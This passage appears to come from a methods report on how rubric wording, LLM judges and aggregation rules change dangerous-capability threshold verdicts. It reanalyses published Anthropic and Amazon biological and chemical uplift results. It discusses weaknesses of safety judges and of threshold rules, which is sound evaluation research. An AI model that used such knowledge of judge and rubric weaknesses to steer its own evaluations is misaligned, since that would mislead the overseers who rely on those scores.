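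In most of the failures, the judge answered "not met" under both versions. This happened for 82.4 percent of the Gemma answers and 64.7 percent of the LLaMA answers. The judge may lean towards "not met", or some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites. For example, if the original requires an answer to recommend urgent care and the reversal requires it to advise against urgent care, an answer that never mentions urgent care correctly fails both. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but do not report how many had this problem.

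A companion experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge got both answers right in 37.7 percent of the 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8 percent, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. A coin toss would have got both right in 25 percent of pairs. If the answers met or violated the criteria as intended, the judge was correct on about 60 percent of individual answers. This low accuracy suggests that the judge struggles to apply criteria whether or not they are reversed.

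Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the rubric text alone. The classifiers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on "met" and on "not met") was 0.80 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. They could predict well even if the judge read every answer carefully, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier can learn which ones. The researchers acknowledge this, and ran the reversals partly to test this explanation.

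### Stronger judges

A 7-billion-parameter judge is far weaker than the models a developer would use for a threshold decision. The most similar tests with stronger judges make the rubric stricter or change its content, but don't reverse individual criteria.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested the same judges with rubric changes that preserved meaning and changes that altered it. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the actions were safe under a written policy, which served as the rubric. For the meaning-preserving test, a model changed the policy's syntax, swapped in synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six properties, such as scope and burden of proof. For the meaning-changing test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered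 the same risks. They also ran identical prompts three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed even though the prompt had not.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on rerunning the same prompt | Additional changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
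| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model among the five, did well on both tests. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did, and all 118 of its changes under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe". All but one of the hundreds of changes by the smaller judges also went in the right direction, but equivalent rewrites affected three of these judges too. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect of any equivalent rewrite on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, changing 6.4 and 9.1 percent of their verdicts beyond the rerun rate.

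Weng and colleagues still rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", because 31 percent of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases. That rating seems harsh, because the 31 percent includes changes that a rerun would have produced, and equivalent rewrites changed no more of this judge's verdicts than reruns did. Randomness is a likelier cause than wording, and repeated scoring can reduce it. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many verdicts the lenient policy should have changed. Claude Haiku changed 32 percent and DeepSeek more than twice as many, so at least one of them probably changed too few or too many.

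Rubric content had an even larger effect in an experiment where the correct verdicts were known. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with planted security problems. They graded 24 correct reports on those problems and 48 with a deliberate flaw, such as a missed or invented finding. A hand-written rubric of six checks passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports, while a rubric of twelve checks written by Claude Opus passed 4.2 percent. Both rubrics rejected every flawed report.

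Changing the judge made little difference here. With Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus 5.5 as the judge, the handwritten checklist passed 96 to 100 percent of correct reports and the generated one passed 0 to 4 percent. The generated checks mostly failed correct reports for leaving out things the task never asked for, such as advice on fixing a problem. A capability rubric with the same fault would place a fully capable model below the cut score, and a better judge wouldn't correct this because it would only follow the faulty rubric more closely.

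Strong judges sometimes apply their own standards instead of the rubric's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which the rubric required Chinese output, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gave credit for English because the request was in English. In another, the rubric asked a programmer to merge similar tests, and GPT-5.4 accepted work that had merged only some of them. These are chosen examples, so they show how such errors happen but not how often.

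### When a verdict survives for the wrong reason

A verdict of "below" can survive every alternative rubric either because the model really is far below the cut score or because the judge gives much the same answer under any rubric. The survival share is the same in both cases. In Bagaria and colleagues' experiment, the reversed criterion was meant to require the opposite of the original. If the two counted as separate specifications, the judge's verdict on a Gemma answer would still survive 83 percent of the time.

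The margin does not help either. If a judge gives every plan 20 points out of 100, the margin against a cut score of 60 is −40 under every rubric, which looks like the result for a model with very little ability.

This risk affects only the rubric choices that the judge applies, such as the wording of criteria and the descriptions of levels. A judge cannot ignore weights, gates or an aggregation rule if a program applies them afterwards. The twelve specifications in the earlier worked example avoid this risk, although a judge that misread which steps each attempt completed would distort the results of all twelve.

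It is therefore better to have the judge answer narrow questions and have a program combine the answers. In a second dataset, where people had marked AI-written responses as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, Asgari and colleagues presented the same ten checks in two ways. With a checklist in which every check had to pass, the judge passed 41 percent of the faithful responses. With a single paragraph, it passed 75 percent, apparently because it no longer failed a whole response over one doubtful point. The change of format had also left the judge to decide how to combine the checks.

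### Planted transcripts with known scores

The evaluator can add test material with known correct scores to distinguish a model that is far from the threshold from a judge that doesn't respond to changes in the rubric. This material must include transcripts that deserve different scores under the same rubric, and rubrics that should give different scores to the same transcript. The hypothetical grid below uses three planted plans and three versions of one criterion about step C. The lenient version gives credit if the plan mentions the step, the strict version only if the plan explains it in full, and the reversed version only if the step is missing.

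| Planted plan | Lenient | Strict | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains step C in full | Met | Met | Not met |
| Mentions step C without explaining it | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Leaves out step C | Not met | Not met | Met |

The reversed criterion would be a bad capability rubric, so the evaluator should use it only in the control and leave it out of the survival share.

A judge can get more than half of the nine cells right while ignoring the rubric, the plan or both, so counting correct cells is not enough. A judge that always answers "not met" gets five right, as does one that reads the plans but applies the lenient version every time. A judge that answers "met" under the lenient version and "not met" under the others, whatever the plan contains, gets six. The pattern of errors distinguishes these judges. Answers that never change along a row show that the judge is ignoring the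 rubric, and answers that never change down a column show that it is ignoring the plan.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar problem with overall accuracy. One of their generated rubrics passed only 5.6 percent of correct reports, yet would score 89 percent accuracy on a test set in which 90 percent of reports are flawed. Evaluators often build test sets by planting defects, so bad examples easily outnumber good ones. Reporting the pass rate for good plans separately from the failure rate for bad ones avoids this accuracy problem.

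For a rule-out evaluation, the most important planted transcript is one that should score above the cut score. If the judge scores that transcript below the cut, a below-cut score for the model is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Writing a new dangerous plan for this test would be hazardous, but the frozen set may already include plans from the human experts who set the baseline. Deleting steps from one of those plans, or making them vaguer, produces weaker versions with known faults.

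Some planted faults should be ones the rubric's authors did not expect. Asgari and colleagues tested this with reports that left out a real security problem the rubric's authors had not known about. A rubric that asked whether the report covered every other real weakness caught all of these reports. After a model reviewed that rubric and deleted the question as too vague, the rubric caught between 8 and 25 percent of them.

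When a good planted plan fails, the evaluator also needs to know which criteria caused the failure. For rubrics in which every check must pass, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame equally among the checks that failed the plan. If three checks reject one good plan and only the first rejects another, the first has a total blame of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 and the other two have 1/3 each. They prove that this rule gives the Shapley value, a standard way of sharing a joint result among its contributors. Calculating it requires only the judge's stored answers and the correct verdicts.

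The control needs more than a few cases. If a judge makes no errors on 30 independent planted cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). The judge also needs to score each case at least twice, as in any rescoring with a model judge. A judge that fails the control is unfit for the multiverse. Planted faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself, so a judge that passes may still miss subtler errors.

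### Separating rubric, judge and transcript in one model

When an experiment uses several rubrics, judges and transcripts, a statistical model can estimate how much each contributes to the scores. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from UK AISI, proposes a family of such models for checking automated graders. In its simplest example, which uses simulated data, a person and a language model both grade 100 answers from 1 to 10.

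The model assumes that behind each whole-number score lies a position φ on a continuous scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into ten intervals, and the interval that contains φ corresponds to the most natural score, with some randomness around it. The probability of a score of j or lower is

P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ − c(j))),

where c(j) is the cutpoint between j and j + 1. The position depends on who is grading:

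φ = β₀ + β₁X, with X = +1 for the language model and −1 for the person.

The difference between the graders is therefore 2β₁. A negative value means the language model grades more harshly, as it does in the simulated data. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for the difference instead of a single estimate. It also estimates the cutpoints from the data, so it does not require the step from 3 to 4 to be as large as the step from 8 to 9.

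The paper adds terms for the answer being graded and for graders who disagree more about some answers than others. Rubric version is not among the predictors it lists, but an evaluator could add it in the same way:

φ = β₀ + judge + rubric + transcript + (judge × rubric) + (rubric × transcript).

The rubric term measures a rubric's overall severity, and the transcript term measures how good a plan is across all rubrics and judges. The judge × rubric term shows whether a judge reacts to a rubric more or less than the other judges do. If a strict rubric lowers φ by 1 on average but the judge × rubric term is +1 for one judge, that judge isn't applying the extra strictness. The rubric × transcript term is large when plans rank differently under different rubrics, and changing the cut score can't fix that.

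For example, suppose the cutpoint between scores of 3 and 4 is 1, and a plan has φ = 0.5 under the original rubric. Its chance of scoring 4 or higher is 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 38 percent. A more lenient rubric that adds 1 to φ raises the chance to about 62 percent.

These estimates require every judge to score the transcripts under every rubric. If the rubrics use scales of different lengths, each scale also needs its own cutpoints.

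A rubric effect near zero is ambiguous for the same reason as a high survival share. If every plan from the AI model is so poor that it gets the lowest score under any rubric, the data don't show how the judge would score a better plan. Including the planted transcripts in the statistical model solves this, because their scores should differ between rubrics. The evaluator should also decide beforehand how small an effect must be to count as negligible. *Skewed Score* mentions a common convention of −0.18 to 0.18 on the φ scale, and the effect is negligible only if the whole range of plausible values lies inside those limits. With few transcripts, the range will usually be wider than that, so the evaluator can't yet say whether the judge follows the rubric.

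## Scoring choices in published capability-threshold decisions

Anthropic and Amazon have both published threshold decisions that rest partly on rubric scores. Neither reports its verdict under a full set of alternative rubrics, but both give enough figures to recalculate some verdicts under another rule.

### A result too close to rule out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of whether the models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic states the uplift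 as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52.)

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. The Opus 4 result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Sonnet 4 kept the lower level of protection. The evidence also included red-teaming by Deloitte, which found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, and a virology task on which the model scored 0.83, where scores above 0.80 counted as evidence of the capability.

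The upper cut score may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control score of 25 percent is 125 percent. Scores above 100 percent may be possible, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the rubric. If 100 percent is the maximum, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4. A raw uplift of 0.8, if it means the difference between the two scores, would have required 105 percent. A fivefold ratio and a 0.8 difference are both attainable only when the control group averages 20 percent or less. On these assumptions, even perfect plans from every Opus 4 user would not have counted as "significant additional risk", and only the lower cut score could have affected the decision. Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the safeguards,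 since the evidence could not rule out the danger.

The ratio is also imprecise. Anthropic gives the scores as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13. If 13 is the standard deviation and the control group had nine people, the standard error of the control mean is about 4.3 points. Moving that mean by one standard error in either direction changes the ratio to 2.1 or 3.0, and 3.0 is outside the acceptable range.

### Points that every participant earns

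A ratio also depends on how many points the rubric gives for things that every participant gets right. The rubric is not public, so the table below is hypothetical. It shows how the ratio would change if the rubric lost or gained 15 of these points.

| Rubric | Control | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 uplift | Opus 4 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 shared points removed | 10 | 27 | 48 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
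| As published | 25 | 42 | 63 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 15 shared points added | 40 | 57 | 78 | 1.4 times | 1.95 times |

The plans and the grades on every other criterion are the same in all three rows. The gap between the Opus 4 group and the control group is 38 points in each row, but the uplift ranges from comfortably acceptable to just short of "significant additional risk". Rescaling each rubric to a total of 100 would change the gap to 45 or 33 points, but not the ratios.

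Fifteen points is an extreme case. If the standard deviation of the control scores really was 13, some people in that group probably scored less than 15 in total, so they could not all have earned 15 shared points. But a much smaller change would be enough. If s is the number of shared points removed, the Opus 4 ratio becomes

(63 − s) / (25 − s),

which passes 2.8 once s exceeds 3.9. A rubric that stopped awarding four points for, say, a readable summary would have moved Opus 4 out of the acceptable range. For Sonnet 4 the same calculation requires the removal of more than 15.6 points, so its verdict is much more secure.

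A gate, meaning a rule that gives zero to any plan with a critical failure, would push the result the other way. Anthropic reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so everyone would have scored zero, leaving no difference between the groups and no ratio to calculate. The gate would have hidden a real difference. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. Counting the failures keeps that information, and Anthropic relied on such counts in its later trials.

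### What the updated rubric did to an older result

One sentence in the Opus 4 card seems to describe a real rescoring. Anthropic writes of its earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that "Deloitte's updated rubric placed Sonnet 3.7's uplift at 1.53×". This most naturally means that Deloitte changed the rubric and then regraded the old plans, but it could also mean that Deloitte had updated the rubric before that trial and nobody rescored anything. Anthropic doesn't say which is right, and it gives neither the figure from the older rubric nor a description of what changed.

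If Deloitte did regrade the same plans, the difference between the old and new ratios would directly measure how a rubric revision affects a threshold result. The ratio of 1.53 alone is not enough to calculate that difference. It also doesn't show whether the new rubric was harsher or more lenient, because a control score of 25 and a Sonnet 3.7 score of 38 would give roughly the same ratio as scores of 40 and 61. Both groups' averages under both rubrics would make both clear without revealing anything about the content of the plans.

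The update also affects how rapid the progress from the earlier model to Opus 4 looks, because the size of the increase, from 1.53 to 2.53, depends on the rubric. Comparing the two models fairly requires one rubric for both, which may be why Anthropic quoted the updated figure.

### Mean, median or best attempt

The same card shows how much the aggregation method can change a score. One test uses unusual questions about engineering harmless biological systems as a weak proxy for the creativity that a novel weapon would require. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Anthropic preferred the mean because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker would not know which of the 30 was correct.

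This reason, which comes from the threat scenario, is persuasive, but it did not decide a formal verdict because the test had no clear threshold score. Anthropic treated a result similar to Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence against a dangerous ability. The new models' mean scores were similar to Sonnet 3.7's mean of 0.41. Anthropic gives no best-of-30 score for Sonnet 3.7, so it is impossible to tell whether the models' best attempts were also similar.

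In one programming test, whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold depends on how its runs are aggregated. The model has to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. A run succeeds if its F1 score, which penalises both missed duplicates and lines removed by mistake, is at least 80 percent. Opus 4's median score was 76.2 percent, so its typical run failed. But Anthropic had set the threshold at success in 20 percent of runs, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 32.6 percent. It therefore crossed the threshold, and Anthropic stopped using the test to rule the ability out.

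Judging by the median would raise the required share of successes from 20 to about 50 percent, because the median passes only when at least half of the runs do. The lower requirement makes more sense for a rule-out test. A model that succeeds one time in three is capable of the task, and a user can often check a program's output and try again, whereas the user can't recognise a correct answer to the biology questions.

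Anthropic's other tests of AI research ability differ in whether they use the average run or the best run. In one, the model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model, and the threshold is an average speedup of 4x. Opus 4 fell below it with an average of 2.99x, though its best run exceeded 4x. In another, Anthropic reports the best run, a speedup of about 73x on a task whose hardest version required 100x. A reader who knows only that a model was "below threshold" can't tell whether its average or its best run fell short.

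The long virology tasks use the best attempt as the score, which is the most lenient way to combine attempts and the most cautious for a developer trying to rule out danger. Opus 4's 0.83 is the best of five attempts. Its mean can't have been higher, and a mean only 0.04 lower would have fallen short of the 0.80 rule-in threshold. Anthropic also collected scores from many versions of each model saved during training and gave them all to the decision-makers. Taking the highest score among many versions makes a finding of danger more likely, which partly offsets other scoring choices that make it less likely.

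### Counting critical failures

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a different trial, related to a higher capability threshold. PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model, and Deloitte again designed the rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives two results, both registered in advance, that would each have been "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". One was an average score more than twice the control group's. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18.

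Opus 4.5 came very close to the threshold on the first measure. Its users averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the control score, which implies a control score of about 0.339. Removing credit that both groups earned, worth about 1 percent of the total, would have raised the ratio to 2. The model was further from the threshold on the second measure, with 5.8 critical failures.

The ratio also depends on which control group the evaluator uses. Biologists in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the earlier Opus 4 trial had two, and the control group with more time scored higher. The published ratio for Opus 4 implies a control score of about 0.274 in the shorter trial. Against that baseline, Opus 4.5 would have had an uplift of 2.4 times. Anthropic was right to compare each model with the control group from its own trial, because otherwise the extra two days would have counted as help from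 the model.

Anthropic called its two marks highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless, and warned that it might change them. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, the mark was now an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10 percent of the total instead of 25. Anthropic considered this more representative of the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol. The card no longer mentions a ratio of 2 as a signal in this trial. Since fewer failures mean a more capable model, a model now has to be more capable to set off the warning.

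The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 critical failures, but it did matter for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in April, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for 12 biologists working with it, which is below the old mark of 4.5 but well above the new one of 1.8. The table applies both marks to each model. Its last two rows use the best protocol instead of the average, which Anthropic did not do.

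| Rule for a signal | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average below 4.5 (November 2025) | No (5.8) | No (6.6) | Yes (4.3) |
| Average below 1.8 (from February 2026) | No | No | No |
| Best protocol below 4.5 | Not stated | Yes (2) | Yes (2) |
| Best protocol below 1.8 | Not stated | No (2) | No (2) |

Under the stricter mark, none of these results gives a signal, however one combines the protocols. Under the older mark, the average gives a signal only for Mythos Preview, and the best protocol also gives one for Opus 4.6. The choice of mark therefore affects the verdict most for Mythos Preview, but its average was only 0.2 failures below the older mark, a small margin with 12 participants.

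Anthropic's argument for the stricter mark is reasonable. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, a protocol with two fails just as one with four does. The argument for keeping the older mark is that it was meant as an early warning, which should come before protocols start to work. As with a gate, the choice between the marks depends on whether users could repair the failures.

The results for Opus 4.5 also changed, from an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures in the November card to 0.61 and 5.6 in the February card. This change is harder to interpret, and Anthropic does not explain it alongside the new figures. The figures for Opus 4 in the two cards agree apart from rounding. A uniformly harsher rubric seems an unlikely cause, because it would lower the score without also reducing the number of failures. With the original control score, 0.61 would mean an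 uplift of 1.8 times instead of 1.97, but whatever changed the model group's score may have changed the control group's too. Neither version reaches the old marks, so the verdict is the same, though a revision of this size would have mattered in a closer case.

### Changes to the threshold itself

By April 2026, interpreting the wording of the capability threshold had become a scoring choice too. The higher of Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds then applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams develop weapons with effects far beyond those of past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they already made such teams more productive. It instead took the threshold to mean a major step, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and found that Mythos Preview had not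 crossed it. The choice between these two readings could affect the verdict more than any change to the weights in a rubric.

Each test in the Mythos Preview assessment also had its own aggregation rule. In one, more than a dozen experts probed the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A median rating of 2 counted as a signal for the lower threshold. The higher threshold required a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2, only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The negative result for the higher threshold is fairly secure, since two experts would be too few even if a rating of 3 counted. In a separate trial, biologists constructed catastrophic scenarios. One sufficiently credible and model-assisted plan would have counted as notable, but the graders found none.

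Anthropic also dropped some tests. In February, Opus 4.6 became the first model to pass the lower cut score on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. Two months later, Anthropic left the set out of the Mythos Preview assessment because of new concerns about the task specifications and the scoring programs. It said the tests it had removed had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions. Removing a faulty scorer is sensible, but reporting whether the six February results hold up under a corrected one would still help readers.

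In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 redefined the higher threshold. A model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The new definition is close to how Anthropic had already interpreted the old wording in April, and makes that reading explicit.

Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Opus 5 because it did not consider the model more capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, so its decision relied more on automated tests. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of the long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. In February, Anthropic had described a score of 0.79 on the same task as "at" the threshold. The company does not seem to treat a difference of 0.01 as decisive, which is sensible for a score based on a handful of attempts.

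Anthropic changed its rule less visibly for a test of whether a model can get designs past the screening used by DNA suppliers. In 2025 it considered a model close to the threshold if the model could get past one screening method and meet most of the criteria for a working design. From February 2026, even the "low concern" level required success for all ten targets in the test. Opus 5 succeeded for seven, which would seem to count as close to the threshold under the older rule but does not reach the lowest level of concern under the newer one.

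Anthropic handled a change of metric more transparently in a test of RNA sequence design. It had found two new measures that better separated recent models, one of which was the median quality of all the designs instead of the quality of the best one. It reported results on both the old and new measures but based the official verdict on the old ones, partly because the human participants in the comparison had worked towards those. Readers can therefore see what the new measures add without wondering whether Anthropic changed the rule after seeing the scores.

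Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on the automated tests, with Opus 5 slightly ahead on some. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had to run a protein-design project on its own for 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. In two attempts, Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs and then none, after getting stuck checking its own work. Rescoring the automated tests could not have revealed this weakness.

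### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Amazon's study of attack planning, published in July 2026, is much larger than any of Anthropic's trials and has a more formal decision rule. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little relevant training, whom they call red teams, to write plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (The group sizes in their results table add up to 531.) One group worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones had been written or revised with the model.

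This design measures uplift in creating a plan and in improving one. For the first, it compares the group that had the model from the start with everyone who began without it. For the second, it compares the revised plans with their first versions.

Under the main rule, a domain shows "material uplift" if at least one metric, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan, has a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of its scale, both for creating plans and for revising them. The significance test corrects for the number of comparisons. In the chemical and biological domains, five ratings for each of five stages, plus four ratings of the whole plan, make 29 metrics. If the correction covers exactly those 29, a metric needs a p-value below about 0.0017 instead of 0.05.

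Only the radiological domain met this rule. Amazon added training data and content filters to address the problem, then repeated the test. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A separate criterion gave very different results. Experts judged whether the instructions in the model-assisted plans were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and a domain passed if at least 10 percent of the sampled material reached that level. All four domains passed, with 69 percent for chemical, 68 for radiological, 26 for nuclear and 19 for biological. The two results are compatible because the main rule measures improvement over the internet, while the instruction criterion has no control group. A model can write excellent instructions without helping much if people can find good ones elsewhere.

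### Changing Amazon's rules

Readers can use the published percentages to test other cut scores for the instruction criterion. The biological domain would no longer pass at 20 percent, and the nuclear domain would also fail at 30 percent. No domain would pass at a cut score above 69 percent. Gupta and colleagues chose 10 percent after discussion with their experts, so a case could be made for other values. The biological domain's result of 19 percent is also too close to 20 percent to be confident that the underlying rate is below it. If that result comes from the 94 model-assisted plans, its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

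Another criterion requires that more than 70 percent of the model's conversations with participants contain scientific or technical instructions. Every domain scored at least 96 percent, so raising the cut score to 95 would not change the verdicts. The verdicts are stable mainly because the criterion is very easy to meet. A conversation counts if a single response contains both a keyword associated with instruction and one associated with science, so nearly every conversation about a technical plan would qualify.

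The main rule is harder to test because the written results contain neither p-values nor scores for individual plans. Readers can therefore assess most changes only by their direction.

| Change to the main rule | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Accept a gain in either creating or revising plans | Radiological stays; chemical might be added |
| Require a gain of 5 percent of the scale | Could only add domains; chemical is the likeliest |
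| Require a gain of 20 percent | Could remove radiological |
| Drop the correction for multiple comparisons | Could only add domains; which ones is unknown |
| Use the average of all metrics instead of any single one | Unknown |
| Use the instruction criterion instead | All four domains pass |

The chemical domain is the most likely addition because Gupta and colleagues report that the model helped people revise the operational parts of chemical plans, with a gain that approached the threshold. They do not give the size of the gain in the text, so it is unclear whether an "either" rule would be enough to add the domain without a lower size requirement. A stricter rule could remove the radiological domain because they describe its result as only slightly above the threshold.

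Accepting a gain in either creating or revising plans would also mean counting an improvement in one while ignoring a deterioration in the other. In at least one domain, the two changed significantly in opposite directions. Requiring both gains avoids this but could miss a model that greatly helps people starting from nothing and does little for those who already have a plan.

A domain can also fail the main rule because its data are too noisy, so failing does not show that the gain is below 10 percent of the scale.

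### Recalculating the reliability criterion

One of Amazon's criteria has enough published figures for a small multiverse analysis. Separate panels of technical and operational experts estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon and of causing mass casualties. For the nuclear domain, they estimated only the chance of acquiring and smuggling the material. The study averaged each panel's estimates, took the lower of the two averages and compared it with a cut score based on how often known plots had reached the same outcome. A domain had to reach the cut score for every outcome.

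| Domain and outcome | Cut score | Technical experts: new / revised plans | Operational experts: new / revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, delivery | 55% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 28% |
| Chemical, mass casualties | 3% | 12% / 11% | 16% / 23% |
| Biological, delivery | 26% | 7% / 7% | 21% / 29% |
| Biological, mass casualties | 4% | 2.6% / 2.5% | 21% / 18% |
| Radiological, delivery | 7% | 28% / 17% | 21% / 28% |
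| Radiological, mass casualties | 2% | 26% / 16% | 20% / 23% |
| Nuclear, delivery | 17% | 8% / 9% | 14% / 14% |

Three scoring choices are debatable. An evaluator could use the lower of the two panel averages, the higher one or their mean. The evaluator could count the new plans, the revised plans or both together, and could require a domain to reach both cut scores or only one. These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications, or nine for the nuclear domain, which has only one outcome.

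| Domain | Amazon's verdict | Specifications that meet the criterion | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Not met | 9 of 18 | 50% |
| Biological | Not met | 7 of 18 | 61% |
| Radiological | Met | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Nuclear | Not met | 0 of 9 | 100% |

The radiological and nuclear verdicts stay the same under every scoring change. The chemical verdict depends on whether a domain must reach both cut scores, because chemical plans always reach the one for mass casualties and never the one for delivery. That choice also matters most for the biological verdict, but the panels matter too. The operational experts thought mass casualties about eight times as likely as the technical experts did. Amazon uses the lower of the panels' averages, so the more sceptical panel always decides the result. This sets a high standard for evidence of risk instead of erring on the side of caution.

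None of these changes would alter Amazon's overall finding, because a domain counts as having uplift overall only if it meets every capability criterion, and the chemical and biological domains already fail the main rule.

The cut scores deserve as much scrutiny as the choice of panel. The radiological domain has the lowest cut score for delivery, 7 percent, because only 3 of 42 known plots reached that stage. Its score of 23 percent would have failed the biological cut score of 26 percent and the chemical one of 55 percent. Different cut scores may be justified, since the historical rates differ. But with only three successes, the true radiological rate could plausibly be as high as about 20 percent. The radiological score would still exceed a cut score set at that rate, so this verdict holds.

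The biological cut score for mass casualties has a weaker basis. The study defines a mass-casualty attack as one with at least 100 casualties, and none of the 89 biological plots in the historical data caused that many. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the four plots with at least ten casualties to set a cut score of 4 percent. The model-assisted plans scored 2.6 percent, which would have exceeded a cut score based on two plots instead of four.

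### One company's rule on the other's results

Anthropic's first trial can be checked against the part of Amazon's rule that covers creating plans. The Opus 4 group scored 38 points more than the control group on a 100-point scale, well over the rule's 10 percent threshold. If the published ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, that gain is about six standard errors, which is clearly significant, and Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points is about three. Both models therefore meet this part of the rule, although Anthropic's own ratio was in the acceptable range for both. Amazon's full rule also requires a gain in revising plans, which Anthropic did not test.

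The reverse comparison needs a ratio, which cannot be calculated from Amazon's written results because they omit the control group's scores. The two standards can still be compared using a control score of 25. Amazon's size requirement is then met at 35, an uplift of 1.4 times, while Anthropic's acceptable range extends to 70. If a model's users average between 35 and 70, the effect is large enough to count towards material uplift at Amazon, but the level of risk is acceptable at Anthropic.

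## What to conclude when rubrics disagree

When reasonable rubrics lead to opposite conclusions, the developer still has to decide whether to strengthen its safeguards. In the twelve-specification example, the model is above the cut score under eight specifications and below it under four. This does not mean there is a 67 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

### Why the share is not a probability

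A poll can estimate what a whole country thinks because the pollster draws people at random. Evaluators instead list the rubrics that come to mind and seem defensible. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* therefore gives the frequencies of specifications no direct probabilistic meaning. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call this kind of uncertainty "possibilistic" in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis. Each defensible analysis gives a possible result, and a result that turns up more often is no more likely to be correct.

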